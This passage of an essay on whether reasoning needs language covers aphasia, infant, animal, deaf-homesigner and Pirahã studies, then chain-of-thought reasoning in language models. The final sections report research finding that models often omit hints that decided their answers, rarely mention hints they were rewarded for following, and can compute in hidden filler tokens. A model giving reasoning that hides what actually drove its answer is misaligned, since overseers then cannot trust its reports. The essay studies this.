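Fedorenko and colleagues find the same separation across many other tasks. They cite patients with severe aphasia who can plan, find their way around, reason scientifically and judge how objects and events are related. In healthy people, the language network shows little activity during arithmetic, working memory tests, and thinking about what other people believe. It also shows little activity when people read computer code, even though code has its own grammar.

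A 2010 study by Varley and other researchers concerns Carruthers's idea that sentences join information from different mental systems. Five people with aphasia had to combine a landmark with the shape of a space, as in the search in the room with the blue wall. The researchers concluded that language was not critical for the task but probably helps with it. This is also the most reasonable reading of the interference experiments.

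Reasoning can also be impaired while language stays largely intact. People with Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, both genetic conditions, have intellectual disabilities but, according to Fedorenko and colleagues, close to typical language. They add that schizophrenia can disrupt reasoning while sparing language, and that some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but speak and understand language normally.

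These cases show that having language isn't enough to reason well, though few philosophers have claimed that it is. They are more useful for showing that the aphasia cases can't be explained entirely by language being fragile and the reasoning tests being easy, because some people have impaired reasoning but spared language.

### When worse language goes with worse reasoning

Studies of larger groups give less clear results, although Fedorenko and colleagues call the evidence from patients unequivocal. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared people with and without aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke.

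In one test, 81 patients had to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner told them only whether each choice was right, and changed the rule from time to time without saying so. Patients without aphasia completed an average of 4.4 out of 6 rounds, while patients with aphasia completed 2.6. Those who understood language better also tended to sort better (a correlation of 0.46). Seven patients had kinds of aphasia that severely affect comprehension, and none completed more than one round.

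In another test, 60 patients arranged pictures to tell a story. Those with aphasia averaged 34.8%, and those without it averaged 60.8%. The two groups did about equally well at matching faces, so the patients with aphasia weren't worse at every visual task. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, though they don't say it is indispensable.

Kean and colleagues reply that such links can arise because brain areas for language lie close to those for reasoning, so a stroke can easily damage both. The larger the stroke, the worse both abilities will tend to be, even if neither depends on the other. They therefore argue that one patient who reasons well without language is more informative than a correlation across many patients.

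Baldo and colleagues adjusted their results for the size of the damage, which was about four times as large, on average, in patients with aphasia as in those without it. But this adjustment doesn't account for which areas the stroke reached. Their earlier work had linked poor scores on the harder items of a matrix test to damage in the left posterior temporal lobe, an important area for language. They accept that separate but overlapping networks for language and reasoning could explain such results.

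The picture tests also give only weak evidence that the patients had a problem specific to reasoning. Patients also had to spot what was missing from a drawing, which needs less reasoning than ordering pictures. The groups didn't differ reliably on this task after the adjustments. But compared with published norms for their age, seven of the 37 people with aphasia were clearly impaired at spotting missing parts, and only five at ordering pictures.

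Baldo and colleagues' more serious challenge concerns which patients researchers have studied. They point out that patients like Varley's have mainly lost grammar and can still understand many words, and they think such patients may also keep some inner speech. In a 2014 study they cite, the patients with aphasia mostly had trouble producing speech, and 82% of them reported that they could hear in their heads the words they wanted but couldn't say them. The patients who reasoned worst in the group studies were those with severe comprehension problems, who presumably can't produce meaningful inner speech either.

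The scores in *Agrammatic but numerate* partly support this objection. All three men matched more than 90% of spoken words to the right pictures. S.A. could also write the names of 24 out of 60 pictures, though he couldn't say any of them. So he may have had some single words to think with. It is much less likely that he could talk himself through a problem in sentences, since he couldn't reliably use sentence structure even when someone else supplied the sentence.

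P.H.'s performance depended on the kind of reasoning tested. Baldo and colleagues report that he understood false beliefs but did very badly on tests of planning and control, including the card-sorting test. Language loss might have caused the poor scores, but so might damage outside the brain's language areas.

*Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues, 2025) reported that people with this degenerative disease, which gradually takes away fluent speech, have trouble understanding what others think. These results are also hard to interpret because this disease, too, can affect areas outside the language network.

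Baldo and colleagues also cite Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a left-hemisphere stroke and later described the silence inside her head. She no longer thought in language, but she could still think in pictures. Baldo and colleagues say that losing her inner speech made it harder for her to reason. Taylor's account is good evidence that a person can notice her inner speech disappear, but it can't show whether that loss or other effects of the stroke made reasoning harder.

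A clear answer would require someone with severe comprehension loss who still reasons well. Baldo and colleagues looked for such cases in their data and found none in the card-sorting test. In the picture-story test, one person with Wernicke's aphasia, which severely affects comprehension, scored 70%. Baldo and colleagues class this score as moderately impaired, but it is higher than the average for patients without aphasia. A single score isn't enough to settle the question. For now, the evidence that adults can reason without grammar is much stronger than the evidence that they can reason without any words.

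### Whether the language network contains all of language

The evidence from scans also depends on whether researchers have identified the right areas. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, argue that they have not. Their letter criticises an earlier article in which Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev described the language network as a distinct part of the brain. They find it implausible that the network would still understand language if we removed it, kept it alive in a vat and fed it text.

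They also say that the usual way of finding the network is circular, because researchers pick out areas that respond to sentences and then describe those areas as specialised for language. They argue that the method averages over many parts of the brain and many uses of language, and that researchers who examine particular aspects of language separately, such as different grammatical forms, find activity across the whole brain. They add that reading isolated sentences in a scanner is not much like everyday conversation.

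Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply to the letter. Kean and colleagues, who include Fedorenko, also defend the method. They say it finds the same network in different languages, for speech and for writing, and with many kinds of material. The same areas respond when people understand or produce language in more natural settings, and damage to these areas causes problems with language. Researchers can also find the network without using sentences, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together.

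The circularity objection does little to weaken the results on reasoning. Kean and colleagues used one set of data to locate the language network and another to measure its response to sentences. More importantly, choosing areas because they respond to sentences doesn't guarantee that they will be unresponsive to logic. These areas could still have responded more to the harder syllogisms, but they didn't.

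The letter's other main point is more damaging. If language also uses many other areas, people could be reasoning in language while the network shows little activity. The patients' evidence helps answer this because it doesn't depend on where researchers draw the network's boundaries. S.A. and G.S. could not understand "The diver splashed the dolphin" with the brain areas they had left, so it is hard to see how those areas could have supplied the grammar for their reasoning.

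Watumull would say that the patients might still have the underlying competence but be unable to use it for speaking or understanding. Scans make this reply harder to defend, because the language network is mostly inactive during reasoning even in healthy people, who have both the competence and the ability to use it. A follower of Chomsky could say that the competence lies outside the network. Monti and colleagues describe a version of this idea in which people think in the "logical form" of sentences, an abstract structure that linguists study. In this version, logical form exists throughout the cortex. That is possible, but such a structure would have no sounds and could survive the loss of English, which would make it very close to Fodor's Mentalese.

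Scans could also miss real uses of language. The fMRI signal lags brain activity by several seconds, so it can blur events that happen quickly. Someone who silently says "backwards" while solving a problem might leave almost no trace in the scan, even if the word helped her. Kean and colleagues accept that people might use words or grammar too briefly for fMRI to detect, and suggest looking for this with electrodes inside the brain. Their groups of 17 to 23 people were also too small to rule out slight effects.

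### Adults who learned to reason with language

All the patients had used language for decades before losing it, so they may have needed it to learn the skills they kept. S.A. had 45 years to learn arithmetic from teachers, hear people argue and talk himself through problems. Varley and colleagues note that number words may help children acquire the concept of number, and that grammar might help them learn to use other structured systems, such as mathematics.

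Kean and colleagues say their study doesn't address how children learn to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues cite scans in which the language network in children is already separate from the areas for other kinds of thinking by about age four. This counts against the idea that children first reason with the language network and later stop using it. But four-year-olds have been talking for years, so their scans can't show how well they would reason if they had never learned a language.

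## Minds without a language, and languages without number words

To find out whether people need language to acquire an ability, researchers have to study minds that developed without it. Infants and other animals have no language, and some deaf people reach adulthood without learning one. Other people speak a full language that has no words for exact numbers, and studying them can help show what those words contribute.

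### Ruling something out before learning to talk

If the keys are in the coat or the bag, and they aren't in the coat, they must be in the bag. Logicians call this inference a disjunctive syllogism:

> A or B. Not A. So B.

To reason this way, a person has to keep two possibilities in mind, learn that one is false, and conclude that the other must be true. But someone who gives up on the coat and tries the bag next will also find the keys, without concluding anything about the bag.

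In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed wordless animations to infants of 12 and 19 months. In one, a doll and an umbrella with identical tops stood behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them and came out with only the object's top showing, so the infants couldn't tell which it was. The screen then dropped and revealed the umbrella, so the cup had to hold the doll. After the umbrella left, the cup revealed the doll half the time and, impossibly, an umbrella the other half.

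Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 12-month-olds looked at the impossible umbrella for 7.6 seconds on average and at the doll for 6.2, and the older infants also looked longer at the umbrella. The infants might have been reacting only to seeing an umbrella twice in a row. So in another version, the umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out. This time the doll was the impossible ending, because it should have been in the cup, and the 12-month-olds looked at it for 6.1 seconds, compared with 4.2 for the umbrella.

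The researchers also measured the infants' pupils and gaze at the moment when the umbrella first revealed which object was in the cup. In comparison animations, the infants had already seen which object went into the cup. When they had to work it out instead, their pupils dilated more, and they looked from the umbrella to the cup in 71% of trials, compared with 50%. Adults' pupils and gaze showed much the same pattern. The psychologist Justin Halberda told Scientific American that infants were doing the same kind of step-by-step reasoning that many adults think they do by silently talking to themselves.

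Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, offer a simpler explanation. An infant may just keep track of two objects and where each one is. When the cup comes out, she no longer knows which object is where. When the umbrella appears from behind the screen, she assigns it to that place, which leaves the doll for the cup. This doesn't require a concept of "or" or "not". Jasbi and colleagues also point out that the difference in gaze was not statistically significant for the 12-month-olds alone.

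Whether an infant relies on logic or on object tracking, she uses what she learns about one object to identify another that she can't see, and she does this without words. So which explanation is right matters little to whether thinking requires language. It matters more to how widely she could apply the ability, since logic works for any subject and object tracking only for objects. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that infants could use a conclusion of this kind to learn which object someone preferred. They could therefore at least use the result to think about people, even if they first reached it by tracking objects.

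### Cups and stickers

Slightly older children do surprisingly badly when they have to act on such a conclusion. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, hid a reward in one of two cups and showed 23-month-olds that one cup was empty. Like several kinds of animals, the children consistently went to the other cup, but they may only have been avoiding the empty one.

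Mody and Carey therefore used four cups, with one sticker hidden in cup A or B and another in C or D. The experimenter showed that A was empty, so B certainly held a sticker, while C and D each had a 50% chance of holding one. A child who only avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer B to the other two. Children aged three to five chose B more often than chance, but children of two and a half did not.

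Even the four-cup test may be too easy, because a child could pass by choosing from the pair the experimenter has just handled. Other researchers tested 100 children with a version in which the experimenter visibly took a sticker out of one cup. If it comes out of A, B is empty and the child should choose C or D. Only five-year-olds did this reliably. But this version requires a different inference ("A or B, but not both; A; so not B"), and younger children might have failed because they didn't realise that each pair held just one sticker.

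One-year-olds may do well with the animations because they don't have to choose between a certain reward and a possible one. Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggest that infants and animals imagine only one place a hidden thing could be, then treat that guess as a fact. To a child who does this, C can look as good as B. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* explains that Leahy and Carey connect this limitation with lacking words for possibility, such as "might" and "must".

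Words seem to help children pass the four-cup test. Even two-and-a-half-year-olds passed when Grigoroglou, Chan and Ganea (2019) used spoken sentences with "not" to tell them where a reward wasn't. The sentences may have given the children a way to represent "not A", or just drawn their attention to the right pair of cups.

Children don't seem to need the word "or" to rule out alternatives, though. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years, who had little experience with words for logical ideas, ruled out alternatives when learning a word, learning a fact about a person and finding the winner of a race. But the toddlers could all talk, so the study can't show what children without language would do.

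### What apes do with a silent cup

Other animals give a clearer test, since apes in the wild grow up without language. In 2004 Josep Call tested 30 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans with two cups, one of which held food. When he shook only the empty cup, it made no sound, and the apes as a group tended to choose the other one. They had neither seen nor heard the food, but they apparently understood that food would have rattled in the shaken cup.

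Call tested several simpler explanations and found that the apes weren't generally attracted to noisy cups, didn't generally avoid cups that someone shook silently, and hadn't learned during the study what the sounds meant. The result is good evidence of causal reasoning, but an ape that worked out one cup was empty might have just avoided it, like the toddlers.

*Chimpanzees recognize that their guesses could be wrong* describes another experiment that bears on whether apes consider both possibilities. Chimpanzees who hadn't seen which of two containers held the food acted to keep access to both while they searched, but those who had seen someone put the food in did not. An animal that had settled on one guess and treated it as fact would have no reason to keep the other container available.

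In 2021, Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon reported that monkeys could pass a four-cup test too. But Jones and Call (2025) write in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* that the extent of such reasoning in animals is intensely debated. Animals can clearly use something's absence from one place to find it in another. Bermúdez would accept this, since he denies only that animals can think about their own thoughts.

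### Growing up deaf without a language

A deaf woman known as Chelsea grew up with hardly any access to language, in a rural family that used no system of signs. She relied on pointing, gesture and mime. According to Baldo and colleagues, she received hearing aids at 32 and began to learn spoken and signed English. She learned many words but little grammar, and produced sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding."

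Researchers gave her wordless tests over the next nine years. She scored average to high average at copying patterns with coloured blocks, doing jigsaw puzzles and spotting what was missing from a drawing. But she consistently scored in the impaired range when she had to arrange pictures to tell a story. She understood the task, since she solved the first item, and she finished with time to spare.

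Chelsea also took a children's version of Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test. She solved all the items that only required continuing a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out how several shapes were related. She never scored above the 9th percentile. Her parents and two sisters scored in the normal range on the harder adult version.

Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling should have lowered all of Chelsea's scores, not just those on reasoning tests. This is a fair point, but school may prepare people for some tests more than others. People can practise fitting things together at home, but few household chores resemble a grid of abstract shapes or a shuffled comic strip. Chelsea's score on a symbol-copying test quickly rose from impaired to average as she got used to writing, so lack of practice affected at least one result. Her parents had far more schooling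 than she did, although they had left after the sixth and ninth grades.

She had also missed decades of conversation and much of what people learn from it about the world. While pregnant, her mother had a type of viral illness associated with deafness, which might have affected Chelsea in other ways, although her brain scans were normal. Deafness itself is unlikely to be the cause, since Braden (1994), in *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ*, finds that it has little or no effect on wordless intelligence tests.

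*The consequences of very late exposure to BSL as an L1* (Woll, 2018) describes a man, M, whose results were quite different. M grew up in East Africa without schooling or contact with other deaf people, and first encountered British Sign Language in his late twenties. He later scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles on the adult version of Raven's Matrices. He scored lower, at the 16th percentile, on the block patterns, which were one of Chelsea's strengths.

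M had spent more than 25 years around signers by then, which could have improved his reasoning. But his signing was still poor. He matched only 16 of 40 signs to the right pictures and understood only one of nine signed sentences with a negation. His case makes it unlikely that early language is essential for this kind of reasoning, though nobody tested him before he met other signers.

Chelsea's results also contrast with those of S.A. and G.S., who did very well on a matrix test after losing their grammar. If her lack of language caused her difficulty, the most likely explanation is that language helps people develop this ability but that they can later use it without grammar.

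Understanding other people's beliefs may follow a similar pattern. Some deaf people who have learned neither a spoken nor a signed language communicate with their own gestures, called homesigns. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) reports that adult homesigners in Nicaragua had not learned to understand false beliefs from watching people alone, despite fairly ordinary social lives. P.H., who had learned a language, kept this understanding when his grammar failed. Like three-year-olds, the homesigners are a problem for Davidson's argument if it requires thinkers to have a full grasp of false belief.

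### Matching seven objects without the word "seven"

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a full language but have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, asked speakers to describe a growing row of spools of thread, and everyone called a single spool *hói*. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", so the language apparently has no word even for "one".

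Before asking for these descriptions, the researchers laid out spools in various ways and asked 14 adults to put out the same number of balloons. Nine of the adults also did the task with the cup.

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even row in front of the participant | 54 of 56 |
| In a row with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line leading away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
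| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one at a time into a cup | 12 of 36 |

Suppose the experimenter puts out seven spools in an even row. A Pirahã woman can lay out exactly seven balloons by putting one beside each spool, without knowing how many there are. If the experimenter hides the row before she starts, she has to rely on an impression of roughly how many spools she saw, whereas an English speaker could have counted them and remembered "seven".

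The participants' answers in the hidden task varied by about 15% of the number shown (measured as a standard deviation). For seven spools, that is about one balloon:

0.15 × 7 ≈ 1

She would therefore usually put down six, seven or eight. For ten spools, the typical error would be about one and a half. People can estimate like this without language. *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009) found that newborns associate groups of 4 to 18 objects with sequences of the same number of sounds.

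### Whether number words create the concept

Such results could mean that people have no concept of an exact large number until they learn number words. Gordon made this seem plausible in 2004, when he reported that Pirahã speakers made mistakes even when they could pair the objects one by one. Frank and colleagues suspect that his materials caused some of these mistakes, because he used batteries on an uneven surface, where they could roll. They think number words are a tool for remembering exact quantities and carrying them from one place or time to another.

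Success with the even row suggests that the participants knew one balloon too many would be wrong. But as Frank and colleagues admit, pairing spools and balloons doesn't require any idea of the total. Other researchers later repeated this task, and Pirahã speakers couldn't consistently match more than three objects even when they could pair them. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews all three studies, concludes that language plays a fundamental role in recognising exact quantities above three. The evidence that the Pirahã understand exact equality is therefore weaker than the 2008 results alone suggest.

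English speakers seem to depend on number words too. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2011), people who had to do a verbal task at the same time fell back on estimating, much as the Pirahã did. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of the extra tasks for each participant and found this effect only with the verbal one, which partly meets Kean and colleagues' conditions for a convincing interference study. These participants had known the concept of seven since childhood, so their mistakes fit well with the idea that number words are a memory tool, but can't show how anyone acquires the concept.

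The Pirahã also differ from English speakers in more than language, and they may have little reason to keep track of exact numbers. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested this explanation with four adult homesigners in Nicaragua, who had jobs and used money every day. All four could recognise banknotes and coins and compare their values.

The homesigners still had trouble with exact numbers. When one of them retold a story about ten sheep, he held up nine fingers. When asked to match sets of disks or knocks on the fist, they were right 93% of the time for sets of one to three, but only 33% for larger sets. Four hearing Nicaraguans who hadn't been to school scored 91% on the larger sets, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling easily explains the gap.

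Another task came closer to testing the concept itself. The experimenter put objects in a box, for example seven, and held up that many fingers. She then stirred the objects, left them alone or changed how many there were. The homesigners almost always repeated her gesture if the number was the same, but never if she had removed one object or doubled the number. In those cases they usually changed their answer in the right direction. They seemed to understand that a set has an exact number and that removing one object changes it, but they had no reliable way to find the new number.

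The homesigners sometimes raised one finger for each object they could see, but none used their fingers to keep track of knocks, when it would have helped most. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that the homesigners may lack a symbol for each whole quantity, or the principle that every number is followed by another that is exactly one larger. Children who learn to count get both from the list of number words.

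The best evidence that the list of number words matters comes from comparing people within one culture. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people in Bolivia, some adults can count much higher than others. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) gave 30 Tsimane' adults a matching task and estimated the point at which each person switched from exact answers to approximate ones. Nobody's exact range went beyond the highest number they could count to. People who count higher may also have had more practice with exact quantities, so this doesn't prove that the words made the difference.

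People can probably grasp that one more object changes a quantity before they have a word for that quantity. But they seem to need some system of symbols to think of exactly seven things rather than about seven. The symbols are usually spoken words, but Spaepen and colleagues mention tallies, written digits and the abacus as possible alternatives. The men with aphasia who calculated in digits show that adults, at least, can use one of these systems without much help from number words.

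### Names for relations

Words may help people learn about relations as well as numbers. In 2005 Jeffrey Loewenstein and Dedre Gentner showed young children two similar boxes, each with a place for a card on top, inside and underneath. The children watched an experimenter put a card in one place at the first box and then had to find a card in the same place at the second. They did better when the experimenter had said the card was going "on", "in" or "under" the box than when she had said it was going "here".

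In a 2013 study, Gentner, Goldin-Meadow and others gave a task of this kind to deaf children in Turkey who used homesigns. They had found that such children didn't express spatial relations in their gestures. The deaf children did worse on the task than hearing children who had performed equally well on another test. This fits the idea that words for places help children compare them, but as with Chelsea, the deaf children had missed much more than those words.

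Psychologists often test relational thinking with pairs of shapes. Given two identical circles, the child or animal should choose two identical squares, not a triangle and a star. In 2014, Stella Christie and Gentner found that children under four usually failed this test. They did better when they heard a made-up name for the first pair and were asked which other pair had the same name. The children may have learned something about sameness from the name, or they may have just worked out what kind of match the experimenter wanted.

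Chimpanzees can also benefit from symbols. Baldo and colleagues cite David Premack's work, in which chimpanzees with language training solved such problems better than those without it. But in 1997, Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen found that three chimpanzees without language training could match pairs as well as one with it. The three had only learned to use plastic tokens, including tokens for "same" and "different". A token may make the problem easier by replacing a relation with a thing. If two circles and two squares bring the same token to mind, the chimpanzee only has to match the tokens.

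Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli doubt that success on this test shows much about relational reasoning. They argue that an animal could pass by noticing how much variety each picture contains, since a picture of identical shapes has none.

Other animals have also passed without learning any tokens. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Thompson reported that 6 of 29 baboons had learned to match pairs by their relation, after thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows could do the same after training only on simpler matches of colour, shape and number. Animals therefore don't need a label to pass the test, although the baboons' slow progress suggests that having one might save a lot of training.

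## What a written chain of thought does in a language model

Writing down an intermediate result can help a language model, much as plastic tokens may help chimpanzees match relations. Researchers can explain part of this benefit by how the model is built and test the rest by changing what it has written.

### Five cups and twenty swaps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can do in sequence before it produces a token. Suppose a model is given a list of 20 swaps of five cups, A to E, such as "swap the cups in places 1 and 3", and has to give the final order.

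If the model answers immediately, it has one pass through its layers for the whole task. Applying the swaps in order would take 20 steps, which may be more than the layers allow. The model could instead work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, then keep combining the results in pairs. This shortcut reduces 20 swaps to one rearrangement in five rounds. A large model might have enough layers for that, if it learned the shortcut in training. But each doubling of the number of swaps adds a round, while the number of layers stays the same, so the model will still fail on a long enough shuffle.

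The model can instead write down each arrangement:

> Start: A B C D E
>
> Swap places 1 and 3: C B A D E
>
> Swap places 3 and 4: C B D A E
>
> Swap places 1 and 4: A B D C E

For each new line, the model only has to find the latest order, look up the next swap and exchange two letters. The letters it writes become part of the text, so they enter the next pass at the first layer, and the model can again use all its layers on them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) analyses problems of this kind, which involve rearranging five objects, and describes writing a partial result as resetting its depth to zero. The model finishes the task in twenty lines. A shuffle of 2,000 swaps would need 2,000 lines, each about as easy as the first, but a mistake in one line would carry into every line after it.

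### What the mathematics says

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from writing more steps. They studied an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their results depend on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
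|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve by doing many things at once |
| About log *n* (around 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and perhaps more |
| Up to some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a power of *n* |

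The cups belong in the third row. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track them by changing state at each swap. The claim that a transformer can't do this for shuffles of every length without writing anything has not been strictly proved. It depends on a conjecture, which most computer scientists accept, that TC⁰ does not contain certain step-by-step problems.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, adds that a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs typically use the chain as working memory, with the written tokens recording the machine's state and the contents of its memory. In these proofs, the chain doesn't have to be in English or make sense to a reader.

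These theorems concern what a transformer could do with ideal settings, so they don't show that training will find those settings. Some of the proofs also rely on small changes to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a large model would probably be impractical to run if the number of passes grew as a high power of *n*. Their work is still good evidence that a chain can do something a single pass can't, and that the chain's length matters.

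### What a token can carry

A written token gives the model more steps, but it can hold very little. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A hidden state made of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

That is nearly 4,000 times as much. Both figures are upper limits, and a model won't use all the room in its hidden states. Some tasks also need little room, such as recording the order of the five cups, which takes less than seven bits and fits easily in a line of text. But when the software picks a token, it discards most of what the final hidden state contained, such as how close another token came to being chosen.

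Later positions can recover some of this from the hidden states at earlier positions, but each layer can read only the output of the layer below. Layer 20 at a new position, for example, reads what layer 19 computed at that position and the earlier ones. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down. If a result first appears in layer 30, later positions can use it only from layer 31 onwards, when few layers may be left to process it. In a standard model, only the written token takes a result back to the first layer, though some researchers have built models that send hidden states back instead of words.

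A chain therefore records only a small part of the model's computation. The omissions alone don't make it misleading, since the order of the cups is all anyone needs to continue the shuffle.

### Cutting and altering the chain

In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large models solved more problems if the prompt contained worked examples, and popularized the name "chain of thought". OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, without needing a user to show them how.

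In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues studied the earlier, prompted kind of chain, which averaged only four sentences. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They either cut the chain short and asked for an answer, or put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the chain probably didn't produce it.

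The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or added the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
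| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

In one algebra problem, 30% of the people in an imaginary country owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked another wrong answer. The chain clearly affected the result here, but on the easy science questions the model usually gave the same answer whatever the chain contained.

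The logic questions show that a chain can affect answers without improving them much. On most of the tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their chains. This makes sense if a more capable model can answer more questions in a single pass, without a chain.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a chain encoded hidden information. They had a model rephrase the chain, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on the exact words. This result applies to a 2023 model that had not been trained to reason at length.

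Cutting or altering a chain can also mislead researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points out that a model asked for the square root of 144 may still answer 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", because it can reach the answer in more than one way. The deleted step might still have helped when it was there. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because the edited chain may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves unpredictably.

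Models sometimes correct errors in their chains of thought without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives the example of a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 a few lines later. Anyone following the written steps would get the wrong answer. The model must have found the right number in a way that isn't in the text.

### Hints the chain doesn't mention

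A more direct test of completeness is to introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether it appears in the chain. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose the answer in that position for new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains contained arguments for the wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

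Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer from the user or an answer in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

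Training for correct answers made the chains somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint even if the answer was wrong. The models learned to use these hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These rates vary widely between models. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rates also depend on who or what judges the answers. In earlier work by Young, three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 answers.

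Reasoning models do seem to be better at this than other models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cues that influenced it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same training. But the rate can vary widely even within one model. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints when solving logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

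*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper replaces chains that failed the hint test with three dots. If the model's answer then changes, the chain helped produce the original answer, even though it left out the hint. So an unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the chain did nothing. But the chain still fails as an explanation, because a reader wouldn't know that the hint mattered.

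*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* counts a chain of thought as faithful only if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. The chain needn't describe every internal computation. By that standard, a chain that leaves out a hint that decided the answer is unfaithful, however much its other steps contributed.

Hints are also an unusual case because they give the model an answer before it starts writing, which leaves the chain less to work out. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore good evidence that models can argue convincingly for answers they reached in other ways, but it doesn't show how often they do this when nobody has suggested an answer.

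### Dots instead of words

A chain of thought also gives the model more positions at which to compute. To test whether the extra positions help regardless of the words, researchers replace the chain with filler, such as a row of dots. Lanham and colleagues found that dots didn't help their model, so the accuracy it gained from real chains, 15 percentage points on the algebra problems, must have come from something other than the extra positions.

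Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use dots placed before its answer. They trained small four-layer models to look for three items in a list whose digits, added position by position, give sums ending in zero. For example, 10, 73 and 27 work because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. On lists of 12 items, the models got every answer right with the dots and 66% right without them, which was close to guessing.

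The dots help because each has its own hidden states, which a reader of the text can't see. The model can add the first and second items at one dot and the first and third at another, and a later layer can then check whether any third item completes one of these pairs.

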